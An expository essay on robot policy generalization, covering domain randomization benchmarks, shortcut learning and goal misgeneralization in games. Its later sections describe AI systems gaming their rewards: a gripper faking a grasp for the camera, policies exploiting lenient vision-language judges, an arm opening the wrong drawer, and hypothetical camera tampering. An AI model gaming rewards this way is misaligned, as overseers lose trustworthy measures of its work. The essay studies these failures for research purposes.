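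Another method generates an image that activates one filter in the network as strongly as possible. In the second layer of the agents trained with random surfaces, the resulting images resembled the red ball surrounded by blue-green. This happened for both arms, so the green floor of the Jaco scene wasn't the cause. These filters are good evidence that the networks had learned to detect the one object whose appearance never changed, but they don't show whether the networks then compute the ball's position. A filter can matter even if its image shows little. Switching off one filter whose image was almost black lowered an agent's success rate from 81 to 72 percent.

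The team froze each LSTM's internal state at its average value. Success changed by at most 8 points for agents trained on plain surfaces but fell by 16 to 33 points for those trained on randomized surfaces. The latter probably used memory to smooth out images that changed at every step. They can't have used it to identify friction or mass, because the physics didn't vary in this study. Restoring the recurrent layer's original random weights did little harm to nearly all the agents, so training barely had to shape this memory.

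The internal result most relevant to the argument from randomization is that, in every layer, randomized agents had more similar activity across test conditions, such as a dim scene or one with a distractor, than agents trained without randomization. Dai and colleagues took this as evidence against a policy that keeps a different strategy for each appearance. That seems reasonable, but similar activity doesn't imply correct behavior, because a network that processes an image from a shifted camera as if it were an ordinary one will reach for the wrong place. For the Jaco agents with joint readings, activity with a shifted camera overlapped with normal activity, yet these agents mostly missed the ball once the camera had moved.

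### Which variations help a current robot

Dai and colleagues used tiny networks with two image-processing layers. Current robots often use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Engineers usually start with a large network pre-trained on images and text, then train it to copy demonstrations.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, fine-tuned one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, entirely in simulation, with 100 demonstrations for each of five two-armed tasks, including pressing a bell and stacking bowls. They varied one factor at a time and then ran more than 10,000 trials on a real robot with a single camera. Averaging their results over the five tasks gives:

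| What varied in simulation | Real-robot success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| Table height, camera position and textures | 34% |
| All five | 38% |

Randomizing camera position and table height helped most. Raising a table lifts the objects on it and changes which movement is right, so table height isn't part of the observation channel. If the table never moves in simulation, a policy can learn to lower the gripper by a fixed amount regardless of how far away the object looks, much as Tobin and colleagues' network could build the table's height into its estimates.

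The settings in the table stayed fixed within each run. Redrawing them at every frame raised the average from 21 to 27 percent for the camera and from 15 to 21 percent for textures, but only from 13 to 14 percent for lighting. This model chooses its movements from the current image, so it couldn't exploit a constant camera offset, and redrawing the camera at every frame shows it many more viewpoints from the same 100 demonstrations. Redrawing might put a policy with memory at a disadvantage, since it can't work out a camera offset that keeps changing.

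### Why lighting mattered more for a humanoid

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLK*, got nearly the opposite ranking. They trained a policy for a humanoid robot that walks to furniture and carries boxes, using images rendered from 3D scans of a lab and an apartment. They then tested walking in the simulated lab with altered lighting and cameras:

| What varied in training | Walking success |
|---|---|
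| Nothing | 41% |
| Camera | 48% |
| Lighting | 87% |
| Both | 90% |

Both rankings can be right, because the studies randomized different properties by different amounts and tested different skills. The humanoid's virtual camera moved by at most 2 centimeters and turned by at most 3 degrees, while the brightness of the light varied almost fourfold and its direction covered the full circle. Walking can tolerate a slightly crooked camera, whereas pressing a bell or gripping a cup leaves far less room for error. At 3 meters, a 3-degree error misplaces a chair by about 16 centimeters, and a run counted as a success if the robot stopped within half a meter. The robot also took new pictures and replanned as it approached.

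A walking robot's head also moves through the room in every run, so even the training data without camera randomization contained many viewpoints, whereas Jin and colleagues' camera stayed still unless they moved it.

The tests also differed. Wang and colleagues compared their four settings only in simulation, and the comparison was designed to test only one mismatch with training, the altered lighting and cameras. Jin and colleagues tested their model with a real camera and a real table, whose positions the simulator could only approximate. The humanoid walked to its target in all 20 real trials in the lab, but its policy had trained with both kinds of variation, so those trials cannot show which one mattered.

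An experiment of this kind measures how far the test conditions differ from training in some respect and how much task performance drops as a result. It doesn't show whether camera changes or lighting changes generally hurt performance more.

### Does robustness to one factor carry over?

Wang (2025), in *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, provides a more direct test of whether robustness spreads from one factor to another. The study trained policies to copy demonstrations of six simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and threading, with a single factor varying in each training set. It then tested every policy under variation in each factor. The camera, for instance, took 100 positions on part of a sphere around the robot. These are the average success rates in percent:

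| Test condition | Trained with no variation | Varied camera | Varied lighting | Varied textures | Varied table height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied camera | 25 | **77** | 24 | 28 | 16 |
| Varied lighting | 56 | 28 | **76** | 45 | 63 |
| Varied textures | 12 | 8 | 16 | **75** | 18 |
| Varied table height | 50 | 17 | 53 | 39 | **73** |

Each policy succeeded 73 to 77 percent of the time on the factor varied in its training. On the other factors, it did about as well as the policy trained without variation, or worse. The largest gain on these other factors was 7 points, from 56 to 63 percent under varied lighting after training with varied table heights. Training with varied cameras lowered success from 56 to 28 percent under varied lighting and from 50 to 17 percent under varied table heights.

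The paper concludes that the factors reinforce each other, but its numbers mostly don't support this. They fit better with Jin and colleagues' finding that combining factors helps because each covers a different mismatch. Camera variation may have hurt performance because the policy had to spread its learning over 100 viewpoints and was then tested from a standard viewpoint that was only one more among them. Dai and colleagues' Jaco agents had a similar problem in the plain scene.

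A small real-robot test used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Varying the camera, lighting, object color and table height together raised a low-cost arm's success at grasping a cube from 28 to 44 percent.

### Varying the camera is not always enough

Training with random cameras encourages a policy to handle different viewpoints, but the network must also be able to do so. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) kept the training data the same and changed the network. One of its tasks was opening a cabinet by a small knob, scored by how far the door opened compared with an expert's attempt.

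Networks of this type cut an image into patches and label each patch with its position, usually its row and column in the image. If the camera moves, the patch labeled row 5, column 8 shows a different part of the room. Nakura and colleagues instead labeled each patch with its three-dimensional position relative to the robot's base, which they calculated from a depth reading and the camera's known position. They labeled the gripper and the planned movements in the same coordinates.

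| Network | Fixed camera | Random cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Positions relative to the robot | 69 | 64 |
| Row and column labels | 59 | 40 |
| Whole image squeezed into one summary | 55 to 60 | 33 to 35 |

All three networks were trained with the random cameras used for the right-hand column, but two of them still lost about a third or more of their performance. On a second task, moving a can, the standard Diffusion Policy succeeded in 1 percent of runs with random cameras, while the network with robot-relative positions reached 97 percent. On a third task, fitting a square part, the labels made little difference (29 percent against 24).

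The robot-relative labels do the subtraction from the gripper example by design, because engineers supply the camera's position and the policy doesn't have to infer it from the picture. The policy works well with cameras outside its training set, though its cabinet score fell from 64 to 51 on views from unfamiliar heights and angles. It also transferred to a real arm opening microwaves, where it outperformed policies given camera information in two other ways, with 30 trials per policy across three pairs of cameras. It needs calibrated cameras and depth readings, and its performance declined as the team added noise to the depth.

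### Shortcuts in generalist policies

In simulation, engineers can randomize the camera position independently of everything else. Real demonstrations rarely have this independence, because a laboratory typically sets up its cameras once and then records a few tasks. In a large pooled dataset, the viewpoint often reveals which task the robot should do. A policy can then use the viewpoint as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in training but isn't what the task is about.

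In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated shortcut learning in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went for a can of Coke instead. The spoon task came from one part of the pool and the Coke task from another.

To study the cause, they modeled a pool of two datasets in which the task-relevant facts $u$, such as object position and instruction, never overlap between the datasets, and neither do the irrelevant facts $v$, such as viewpoint. Within each dataset, $u$ and $v$ are independent. The strength of the link between them in the whole pool, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

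$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within each dataset, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one object position, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions, $C$ is 8 and the link drops to one third. But the viewpoint still reveals with certainty which dataset a recording came from, and so which four positions are possible. More variety inside each dataset makes the shortcut a smaller part of what there is to learn, but only overlap between the datasets starts to remove it.

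Their real-robot experiment supports this. They fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model, on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy often ignored the instruction and did the task paired with that viewpoint in training, succeeding in 20 percent of trials. They then added recordings of a third object filmed from both viewpoints. The shortcut behavior disappeared and success rose to 75 percent, although the policy still hadn't trained on either swapped combination. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint also raised success, to 55 percent.

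Adding the third object weakened the link between viewpoint and task but didn't remove it. If each camera filmed its own object and the shared one equally often, the viewpoint gave half a bit of information about the object, down from one bit. Apparently that reduction was enough for the policy to learn to use the instruction.

When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in simulation from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, a smaller model's success on swapped combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. *When Listening Becomes Easier* argues more generally that more data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation.

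 *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) adds that a policy may end up choosing among memorized movements by how the scene looks.

### Benchmarks that separate the cues

A standard test can hide all this if it resembles the training data. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with small changes in where the objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the objects further. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had all scored above 90 percent on the standard test. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once an object had shifted by more than about 0.2 simulator units, while the stronger π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4.

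The way the policies failed is more informative than their scores. When the team removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still went to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup in the bottle's place, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm still fetched the salad dressing. Object positions had barely varied in training, so a policy could succeed without tracking the object. Position was part of the latent state here, but the policy learned to ignore it.

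Later benchmarks vary more of the system. *See What Matters* (2026) describes LIBERO-Plus, which has 10,030 test tasks covering seven kinds of change. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps the tasks fixed and alters only the hardware. One of its faults rotates every movement command by 2 to 25 degrees, as a miscalibration between the camera and the arm would. This error doesn't show in a still image. *Reflective VLA* (2026) introduces a test that swings the external camera up to 75 degrees to either side and keeps it there for the whole run. A policy with memory can work out the new viewpoint from how the picture changes when the arm moves.

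Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven current models with 22 kinds of disturbance that had not been added to the models' training. Success rates fell from between 79 and 97 percent without disturbances to between 40 and 63 percent with them. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored exactly 95 percent on the undisturbed tasks but differed in whether they depended on joint readings. When the benchmark withheld those readings at its strongest setting, AVA-VLA kept only 5 percent of its normal success, while GR00T-N1.7 did about as well as at the mildest setting.

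Extra sensors can also hide how much a policy depends on the position of its outside camera. Many robots have a second camera on the wrist, which is unaffected when the outside camera is moved. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) masks the wrist camera in both training and testing for this reason. Nakura and colleagues' cabinet policies had a wrist camera, which may account for some of their tolerance of camera movement, but not for the differences among networks that all had one.

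### A rule, and two results that strain it

These results support the rule that a policy becomes insensitive to what varied in training and may keep relying on what did not. The variation has to be independent of the task, as the experiment with ten viewpoints showed, and wide enough to cover the test conditions. "Insensitive" here describes the policy's actions. Nakura and colleagues' network moves almost the same way when the camera moves because it uses the camera's position in every calculation.

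Nakura and colleagues' other networks fit the first half of the rule poorly, since they trained on random cameras and still did much worse than with a fixed one. Training on variation encourages a network to become insensitive to it, but whether it does depends on the network's design and the amount of training data.

Jin and colleagues' experiment with reinforcement learning fits the second half of the rule less well. They first trained a model by imitation on unvaried simulations, and it succeeded in 5.6 percent of real trials. Further training by trial and error in the same unvaried simulator raised this to 33.4 percent, close to the 38 percent that imitation had reached with all five factors varying. Adding variation to the trial-and-error stage brought it to 42.8 percent. One likely reason trial and error helped even without added variation is that a policy that acts for itself reaches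 arm positions and makes mistakes that aren't in the demonstrations, so the state varies even though the graphics don't. The rule includes the word "may" because an unvaried feature is available as a cue, but only a test on a particular policy can show whether that policy uses it.

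## The difference between estimating a state and having a goal about it

A thermometer tracks a room's temperature but does nothing to change it. If it is wired to a fan that speeds up with the heat, the fan's behavior tracks temperature too, but the fan need not have a cool room as its goal. Placed in front of a radiator, it will blow hot air around the room and speed up as the room gets hotter. Here, a policy's goal is the outcome it selects its actions to bring about, including in situations where the methods that worked in training no longer work.

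OpenAI's robot hands also tracked things they weren't pursuing. A probe could read the cube's size from the policy's memory, and the policy may well have adjusted its grip to that size, but it wasn't trying to make the cube bigger or smaller. Pursuit is a real question only for the cube's orientation, which the hand both responds to and changes. The experiments on pose noise, wiped memory and moved cameras don't answer it, because they measure how well a policy's actions follow the state. A policy could do well on all of them whether it was pursuing the cube's orientation or something that happened to correlate with it.

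### What the hand's training paid for

At each step, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the policy a reward of

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

where $d_t$ is the angle between the block's orientation and the target before the action, and $d_{t+1}$ is the angle after it. The 5 points for arriving and the penalty of 20 for a drop came on top of this. Leaving aside the slight discount on later rewards, the progress terms for one target add up to the starting angle minus the final angle, because everything in between cancels. Turning the block half a radian the wrong way and then back earns nothing. A hand that starts 1.5 radians (86 degrees) from the target and gets within the required 0.4 radians collects 1.1 for progress and 5 for arriving. One drop wipes out more than three such successes.

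The simulator computed these angles from the block's true orientation, although the policy received only a noisy version. The value network, used only in training, also received the true state. In Akkaya and colleagues' 2019 system, its inputs included every position and velocity in the simulator, 338 numbers in all. Training makes an action more likely when its results are better than the value network predicted. The object's true motion therefore determined both the reward and the prediction it was compared with, so a policy gained nothing from a sensor reading that falsely indicated success.

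The target orientation is an input, and changing it changes where the hand turns the cube. This doesn't show that the engineers have given the policy a goal, since turning a steering wheel also changes where a car goes, and a car has no goals. The 2018 policy received the target only as the rotation still needed to reach it. A policy that had merely learned which finger movements go with which remaining rotation would respond to new targets just as well as one that was trying to bring the cube into position.

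### Three things the hand might be pursuing

A robot hand that reliably turns a cube to a target orientation could be doing at least three things. It may select movements that bring the real cube to the target. It may select movements that bring the estimated orientation to the target, so that its input shows no remaining rotation. Or it may have no goal about orientation and repeat, for each kind of reading, the finger movements that worked before. A real network could mix these, and the mix could vary by situation.

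| Situation | Pursues the real orientation | Pursues the estimated orientation | Repeats movements that used to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary run | Turns the cube to the target | Turns the cube to the target | Turns the cube to the target |
| A push knocks the cube askew | Turns it back | Turns it back | Turns it back if training covered that position |
| The usual movements stop working, but others would work | Switches to others | Switches to others | Keeps making the usual ones |
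| A finger over the cube makes the estimate match the target, and the joint sensors show that nothing has turned | Uncovers the cube and turns it | Leaves the finger there | Does whatever went with that reading in training |

During training, the simulator applied small random forces to the block and varied its friction and the strength of the motors, so a fixed sequence of movements would have failed constantly. This rules out the simplest habits, but the policy could still have learned a large collection of habits, one for each kind of situation the simulator produced, because such a collection would earn full reward in training.

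Noise in the pose readings makes the real orientation differ from the estimated one, so it could in principle show which of the two a policy tracks, but in the 2018 training the difference was usually too small to affect the reward. The constant error in each episode's orientation reading had a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, and the hand succeeded if the block was within 0.4 radians of the goal. A policy that drove the reading exactly to the goal would leave the real block off by about 0.1 radians and still earn the 5-point reward for success nearly every time.

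### An action that changes the estimate and not the cube

Suppose the hand can lay a finger across the cube so that the pose estimate jumps to 0.3 radians from the target, while the real cube stays 1.5 radians away. Covering the cube takes half a second and carries almost no risk, while turning it to the target takes several seconds and risks a drop. What the policy learns about covering depends on what the simulator contains and where the reward comes from.

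If covering happens in training and the reward comes from the true state, covering earns zero because the true angle hasn't changed, while turning the cube earns a reward of 6.1. Covering also wastes time and leaves the policy with a false reading to act on. Training will therefore make covering rarer, and where a finger has to cross the cube, it will favor a policy that gives the reading less weight while the finger is there. The policy ends up behaving as though it pursued the real orientation for the kinds of covering that training included.

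If covering never shifts the estimate in the simulator, training gives no evidence about whether a policy would exploit the trick, because policies that would and policies that wouldn't get the same score. The robot hands were trained in nearly this situation. OpenAI trained its policy without running the vision network, so no finger movement could change the network's output. Handa and colleagues' DeXtreme hand is an even clearer example. On the real robot, the hand's own fingers caused jumps in the estimated pose, but the simulator imitated those jumps at random moments, so the policy couldn't cause or prevent them.

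(The 2018 simulator did link some sensor errors to actions. It froze the reading of a tracking marker whenever the marker came close to another marker or to the block. A hand could cause that, but it gained no reward from doing so.)

If the reward comes from the camera's estimate, covering increases the reward, and a learner that does it by chance will do it again. The estimated angle falls from 1.5 to 0.3, which earns 1.2, and the apparent arrival earns another 5. The total is slightly more than the hand gets for actually turning the cube to within 0.4 radians, and covering takes a fraction of the time with little risk of losing 20. When the finger lifts, the estimate swings back and the hand may lose some of the progress reward, but it keeps the 5.

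Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point in general form. They draw a causal diagram and ask whether an agent could gain reward by influencing a given part of it. One part is the relationship between the state and the observation, which for the hand would include whether a finger blocks the view. If the reward function uses the observation, the diagram has a path from the agent's action, through that relationship, to the reward. The agent may then have a reason to corrupt the observation, which they call tampering with the reward function's input. In their hypothetical example, an agent whose reward counts the diamonds in view tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera.

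If the reward is instead computed from the true state, that path disappears. An observation can then affect the reward only by changing what the agent does next, so under Everitt and colleagues' rule the agent's only reason to influence an observation is to make it more informative. A capable agent with the hand's reward would have a reason to move a finger out of the camera's way, but no reason to block the camera with one.

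They also point out that an agent has some reason not to tamper with its observations when the reward function uses the same ones, since it needs the information itself. For example, a robot hand that covers the cube to fool the reward function also loses its own view of the cube. This reason is weaker when the reward function uses a separate camera.

This analysis is about which behavior earns more reward, and it assumes the agent can find that behavior. It doesn't establish what a trained network will pursue in situations absent from its training. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the diagrams give only partial evidence about incentives, since a missing path proves that the agent has nothing to gain by tampering, but the presence of a path shows only that it might gain something.

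### Rewards that come from a camera

Rewards based on the true state are easy to compute in a simulator but mostly unavailable outside one. A robot learning in a kitchen has no built-in record of the cup's true position, so a person or an automated system has to judge its performance from observations.

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgments. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and a model learned a reward from the choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its gripper in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The team fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

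The policy could learn this behavior without any goal about appearances or any intent to deceive its judges. Clips with the gripper in that spot won comparisons, so training made the policy put the gripper there. The policy may have had no information about the camera.

Many teams have since replaced the human judge with a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot policy entirely on such a model's judgments of whether the task was complete. Over five training runs, the reward kept rising but the policy never completed the task. The model often labeled the task complete too early, for example as soon as the arm had picked up an object it still had to place.

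To fix this, they improved the wording of the judge's instruction. A second model repeatedly rewrote it, and they kept each rewrite that scored higher on a few demonstrations with known outcomes. The score was the share of unfinished moments correctly judged unfinished, plus one hundredth of the share of finished moments correctly judged finished. An instruction that makes the judge always answer "not done" therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01 but teaches a robot nothing, so they ran the search several times from different starting points. The improved instructions led to better policies, including on a real arm that learned to put a lid on a pot.

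In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on 40 tasks. Robots started from random movements and learned from a model's running estimate of their progress. They reached a success rate of at least 50 percent on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. In most failures, estimated progress was high but real progress was low. With the team's own judge, which was trained on videos of robots, they reached that success rate on 24 tasks, and the failures came more often from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from.

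When the team trained a version of their judge only on expert videos (plus some played backward), exploitation became much more common. That version scored scenes too highly when they merely looked close to finished. Videos of competent robots contain few near misses for a judge to learn from, and a policy in training produces many.

### The wrong drawer

A policy can earn a high reward for the wrong behavior even when nothing blocks the camera. In *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a reward model called RoboReward often gave a real robot arm top scores for handling the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. Training with RoboReward raised the arm's success rate from 20 to 55 percent, while training with the team's own reward model, Robometer, raised it to 85 percent.

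Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, then found a similar weakness in Robometer. They told a simulated arm to open the middle of three drawers, with the upper one already partly open as a distraction. They trained copies of one policy further, each on a different reward, and used the simulator's true state to count what each copy did. They then ran some of the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials per row of the table. The table gives percentages of trials, and "wrong drawer" means the arm opened the upper drawer further and failed at its task.

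| Reward used for further training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Robometer | 27 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| RoboReward | 23 | 26 | Not run | Not run |
| The simulator's record of task completion | 31 | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31 | 16 | 18 | 11 |

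The Robometer and completion rows give about as clean a comparison as this subject offers, because the starting policy, training method and amount of practice were the same and only the source of the reward differed. Both rewards made the arm better at its job, but the camera-based one also made it nearly twice as likely to open the wrong drawer. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem.

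The reward model, Robometer, would also have looked fine overall. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, it scores the success higher 85 percent of the time. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, this falls to 54 percent, barely better than chance. The overall figure is high because the arm achieves very little in most failures, which makes them easy to spot.

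Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that pursues reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let $p(c)$ be the share of attempts that end in outcome $c$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. Under light training, when $\beta$ is large,

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

so an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The differences are 0.32 and 0.29, so both outcomes should grow at nearly the same rate at the expense of attempts that achieve little. In simulation, successes grew by a factor of 1.6 and wrong drawers by 1.8. The reward model never had to prefer the wrong drawer. It only had to prefer it to doing nothing much.

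The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could use it to predict trouble before training. Its predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and seven of them were made beforehand. In the most striking study, the robot had to stack a red cube with a decoy of nearly the same color beside it. The share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20 to 69 percent in the one arrangement the formula flagged and fell to zero in the other two.

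Their repair uses the simulator's state to correct the images. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it had started, rendered the images again and scored them with the same reward model. The new images therefore show the upper drawer only as far open as it was at the start, however far the arm pulled it. Wrong-drawer attempts scored 0.19 on average instead of 0.61, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts, so by the formula they should no longer become more common. The repair restores part of the advantage of a true-state reward. It needs a simulator during training, but the benefit carried over to the real arm.

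These results do not show that the policy has a goal about camera images or scores. The arm opened a real drawer and the camera recorded it accurately, but the reward model misidentified which drawer the instruction meant. The table would look the same whether the policy selected actions to raise its score or had simply become more inclined to open the upper drawer. One could distinguish these explanations by giving the policy information that the scoring had changed and checking whether it switched drawers without further training.

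### When the range of action widens

*Environmental goals*, an encyclopedia-style article on Arbital by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the general problem. Suppose we want a machine to put an apricot on a plate. The machine sees the room through a video camera, and a person presses a reward button on seeing an apricot there. As long as supplying an apricot is the only way to get the button pressed, learning to get reward and learning to supply apricots are the same thing. They differ once the machine can easily make fakes or get control of the button.

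The article turns this into a toy problem that an experimenter could build. Variables $E_1, \dots, E_n$ describe the environment, and $E_1$ is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complicated sensory signal $S$ that depends on all of them, takes actions $A$ and gets a reward $R$. In the first phase, the experimenter restricts the actions to a narrow range, say between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, only the first $m$ variables can change and the others stay at zero, and then

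$$E_{m+1} = \dots = E_n = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; R = E_1$$

Later the experimenter lifts the restriction, so the agent can also change the remaining variables. Some settings of these variables produce reward without an apricot, and do so more easily than apricots do. Arbital's article predicts that an agent trained by current methods would first learn to supply apricots and then switch to the easier source. Ideally, the agent would use its new abilities to supply more apricots.

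Another condition is that the agent's actions can interfere with $S$, for example by putting a TV screen showing an apricot in front of the camera. Otherwise, some part of $S$ might always match $E_1$ perfectly, and an agent that seemed to have solved the problem might only have learned to pursue that part of the signal.

The hand fits this scheme fairly well. $E_1$ is the cube being at its target, and $S$ is the set of pose and fingertip readings. The simulator is the restricted phase, because no finger movement there can fool a vision network, and the real robot is the wider phase. One difference is that the hand's network stops learning when it leaves the simulator, so it can't discover how to fool the vision network and learn to prefer doing so. It can only act on dispositions it already had. Robots that keep learning from a camera-based reward after leaving the lab, as in the work on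 Robometer, are closer to the toy problem as Yudkowsky stated it.

The article suggests two approaches. One is to find a training method that singles out the hidden cause, the apricot, while the agent is still too limited to interfere with the evidence. The other is to widen the agent's range of action repeatedly, each time opening up a new way to fake the reward, and to give the agent an extra signal whenever it fakes the reward. The experimenter then switches off the extra signal, widens the range again and checks whether the agent avoids the new way of faking the reward. The agent must also get better at supplying apricots, so one that merely stops learning doesn't count as a solution.

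Yudkowsky doubted that the second approach would address the core problem, because an agent might learn only not to tamper with its own reward. If somebody else interfered with the button, the agent might not know that the apricots still mattered. He still thought the approach was worth trying, partly because it was much closer to something researchers could run with existing tools.

Randomizing the sensors does not separate the reward from the outcome. The simulator can repaint the cube, shift the cameras and add noise to every reading, but the reward is still high exactly when the cube actually reaches its target orientation. A policy that pursues the cube's orientation and a policy that pursues the reward signal itself would therefore act alike, however widely the sensors are randomized. Telling them apart would require simulations where the reward is wrong. Engineers have a good reason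 to keep those out of training, because a policy would learn to collect the mistaken reward.

### What would count as evidence of a goal about the state

One kind of evidence that a policy has a goal is that it reaches the same result by new means when the old means fail. Akkaya and colleagues' broken-joint experiment comes close to this. The simulated hand partly recovered after losing a joint mid-run, which suggests the policy was flexible enough to keep producing the outcome with a damaged hand. This evidence is weaker than it looks because training had varied the strength of the motors, and movements suited to a weak joint may also work with a dead one. The experiment also can't show whether any goal was about the real cube or the estimated one, because the two moved together throughout.

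To make that distinction, the test has to give the policy a way to change the estimate without turning the cube. A single mistake would prove little, because a hand that stops turning the cube when its estimate is wrong may still have the goal of turning it, just as someone who misreads a clock and arrives late was still trying to be on time. The test is informative only if the policy can detect the error, for example from joint readings showing that a finger is lying across the cube and that nothing has rotated. A policy with a goal about the real cube should then lift the finger and look again. If it stops with the finger in place, its goal is more likely to be about the estimate.

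It also matters whether the policy encountered a given source of estimation error during training. Training on true-state rewards can teach a hand to avoid covering the cube with its index finger without teaching it anything about shadows, reflections or a bumped camera. A sensible experiment would train a policy on some of these sources of error and test it on the others. It could run entirely in simulation, with a vision network in the loop so that the hand's movements affect the estimate. Neither of OpenAI's papers on the hand reports such a test.

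A defender of the hands can fairly reply that rewards from the true state already supply some evidence. Over thousands of simulated years, the hand earned reward only for actually turning the cube. It kept bringing the cube to the target even though random pushes, slippery surfaces and weak motors disrupted its movements. It also developed several grips that people use, though nobody rewarded particular grips. On this view, anyone who says the hand has a different goal should bear the burden of proof.

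The reply is a good argument against the idea that the hand follows a fixed routine, but it is much weaker on whether the policy tracks the cube's real orientation or the estimated one. The policy receives the remaining rotation as four numbers, and learning to bring them to their zero-rotation values is at least as simple as learning to bring a hidden cube into position. Training rewarded both equally, so the simulated years support both equally. A correct reward also doesn't guarantee that a policy will pursue what the reward measures, and some agents trained with correct rewards have turned out to have learned a different goal.

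## Experiments in which the learned goal differed from the intended one

An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations, using video games. Like OpenAI's robot hands, the agents trained with an accurate reward and plenty of variety, since the layouts of the games changed from level to level.

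### A coin that never moved

In one of the games, CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. The team trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps, with only the pixels on the screen as input. In every training level the coin was at the far right, beside a wall.

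The team then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The team also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agents missed it less often, so the coin still had some influence on them. But when Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), their agent scored almost the same with a visible coin as with an invisible one.

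In every training level, going to the coin, running to the right, and going to the wall had all earned the same reward. To test whether agents were heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made it passable. All 114 times that an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The value network, however, predicted the highest reward just in front of the wall, and adding a coin to the picture made no discernible difference to its predictions. A researcher who inferred the policy's goal from its value network would therefore have been wrong.

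The problem was fairly easy to reduce. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels made the agents miss it far less often, and larger shares helped more. Missing the coin in 2 percent of levels lowers an agent's average reward by at most 0.2 points out of 10. That difference seems small, but nothing in training offsets it, because in the other 98 percent of levels an agent that goes for the coin does just as well as one that runs to the end.

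A similar experiment in a maze was less encouraging. The agent, a mouse, learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The team then let the cheese appear anywhere within a gradually larger region around the corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, probably because the corner remained a good place to start looking.

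An agent can also learn to pursue something that is only a means to the intended goal. In a third game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was always sensible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

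The closest parallel among the robots described so far is the arm that, after researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, reached for the place where it usually stood. That arm had learned by copying demonstrations, without any reward.

### Color against shape

Langosco and colleagues also ran a cue-conflict test on appearance. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, excluding those where the line blocked the way to the gem. The maze's layout, size and background textures varied during training, but the target was always both yellow and a line.

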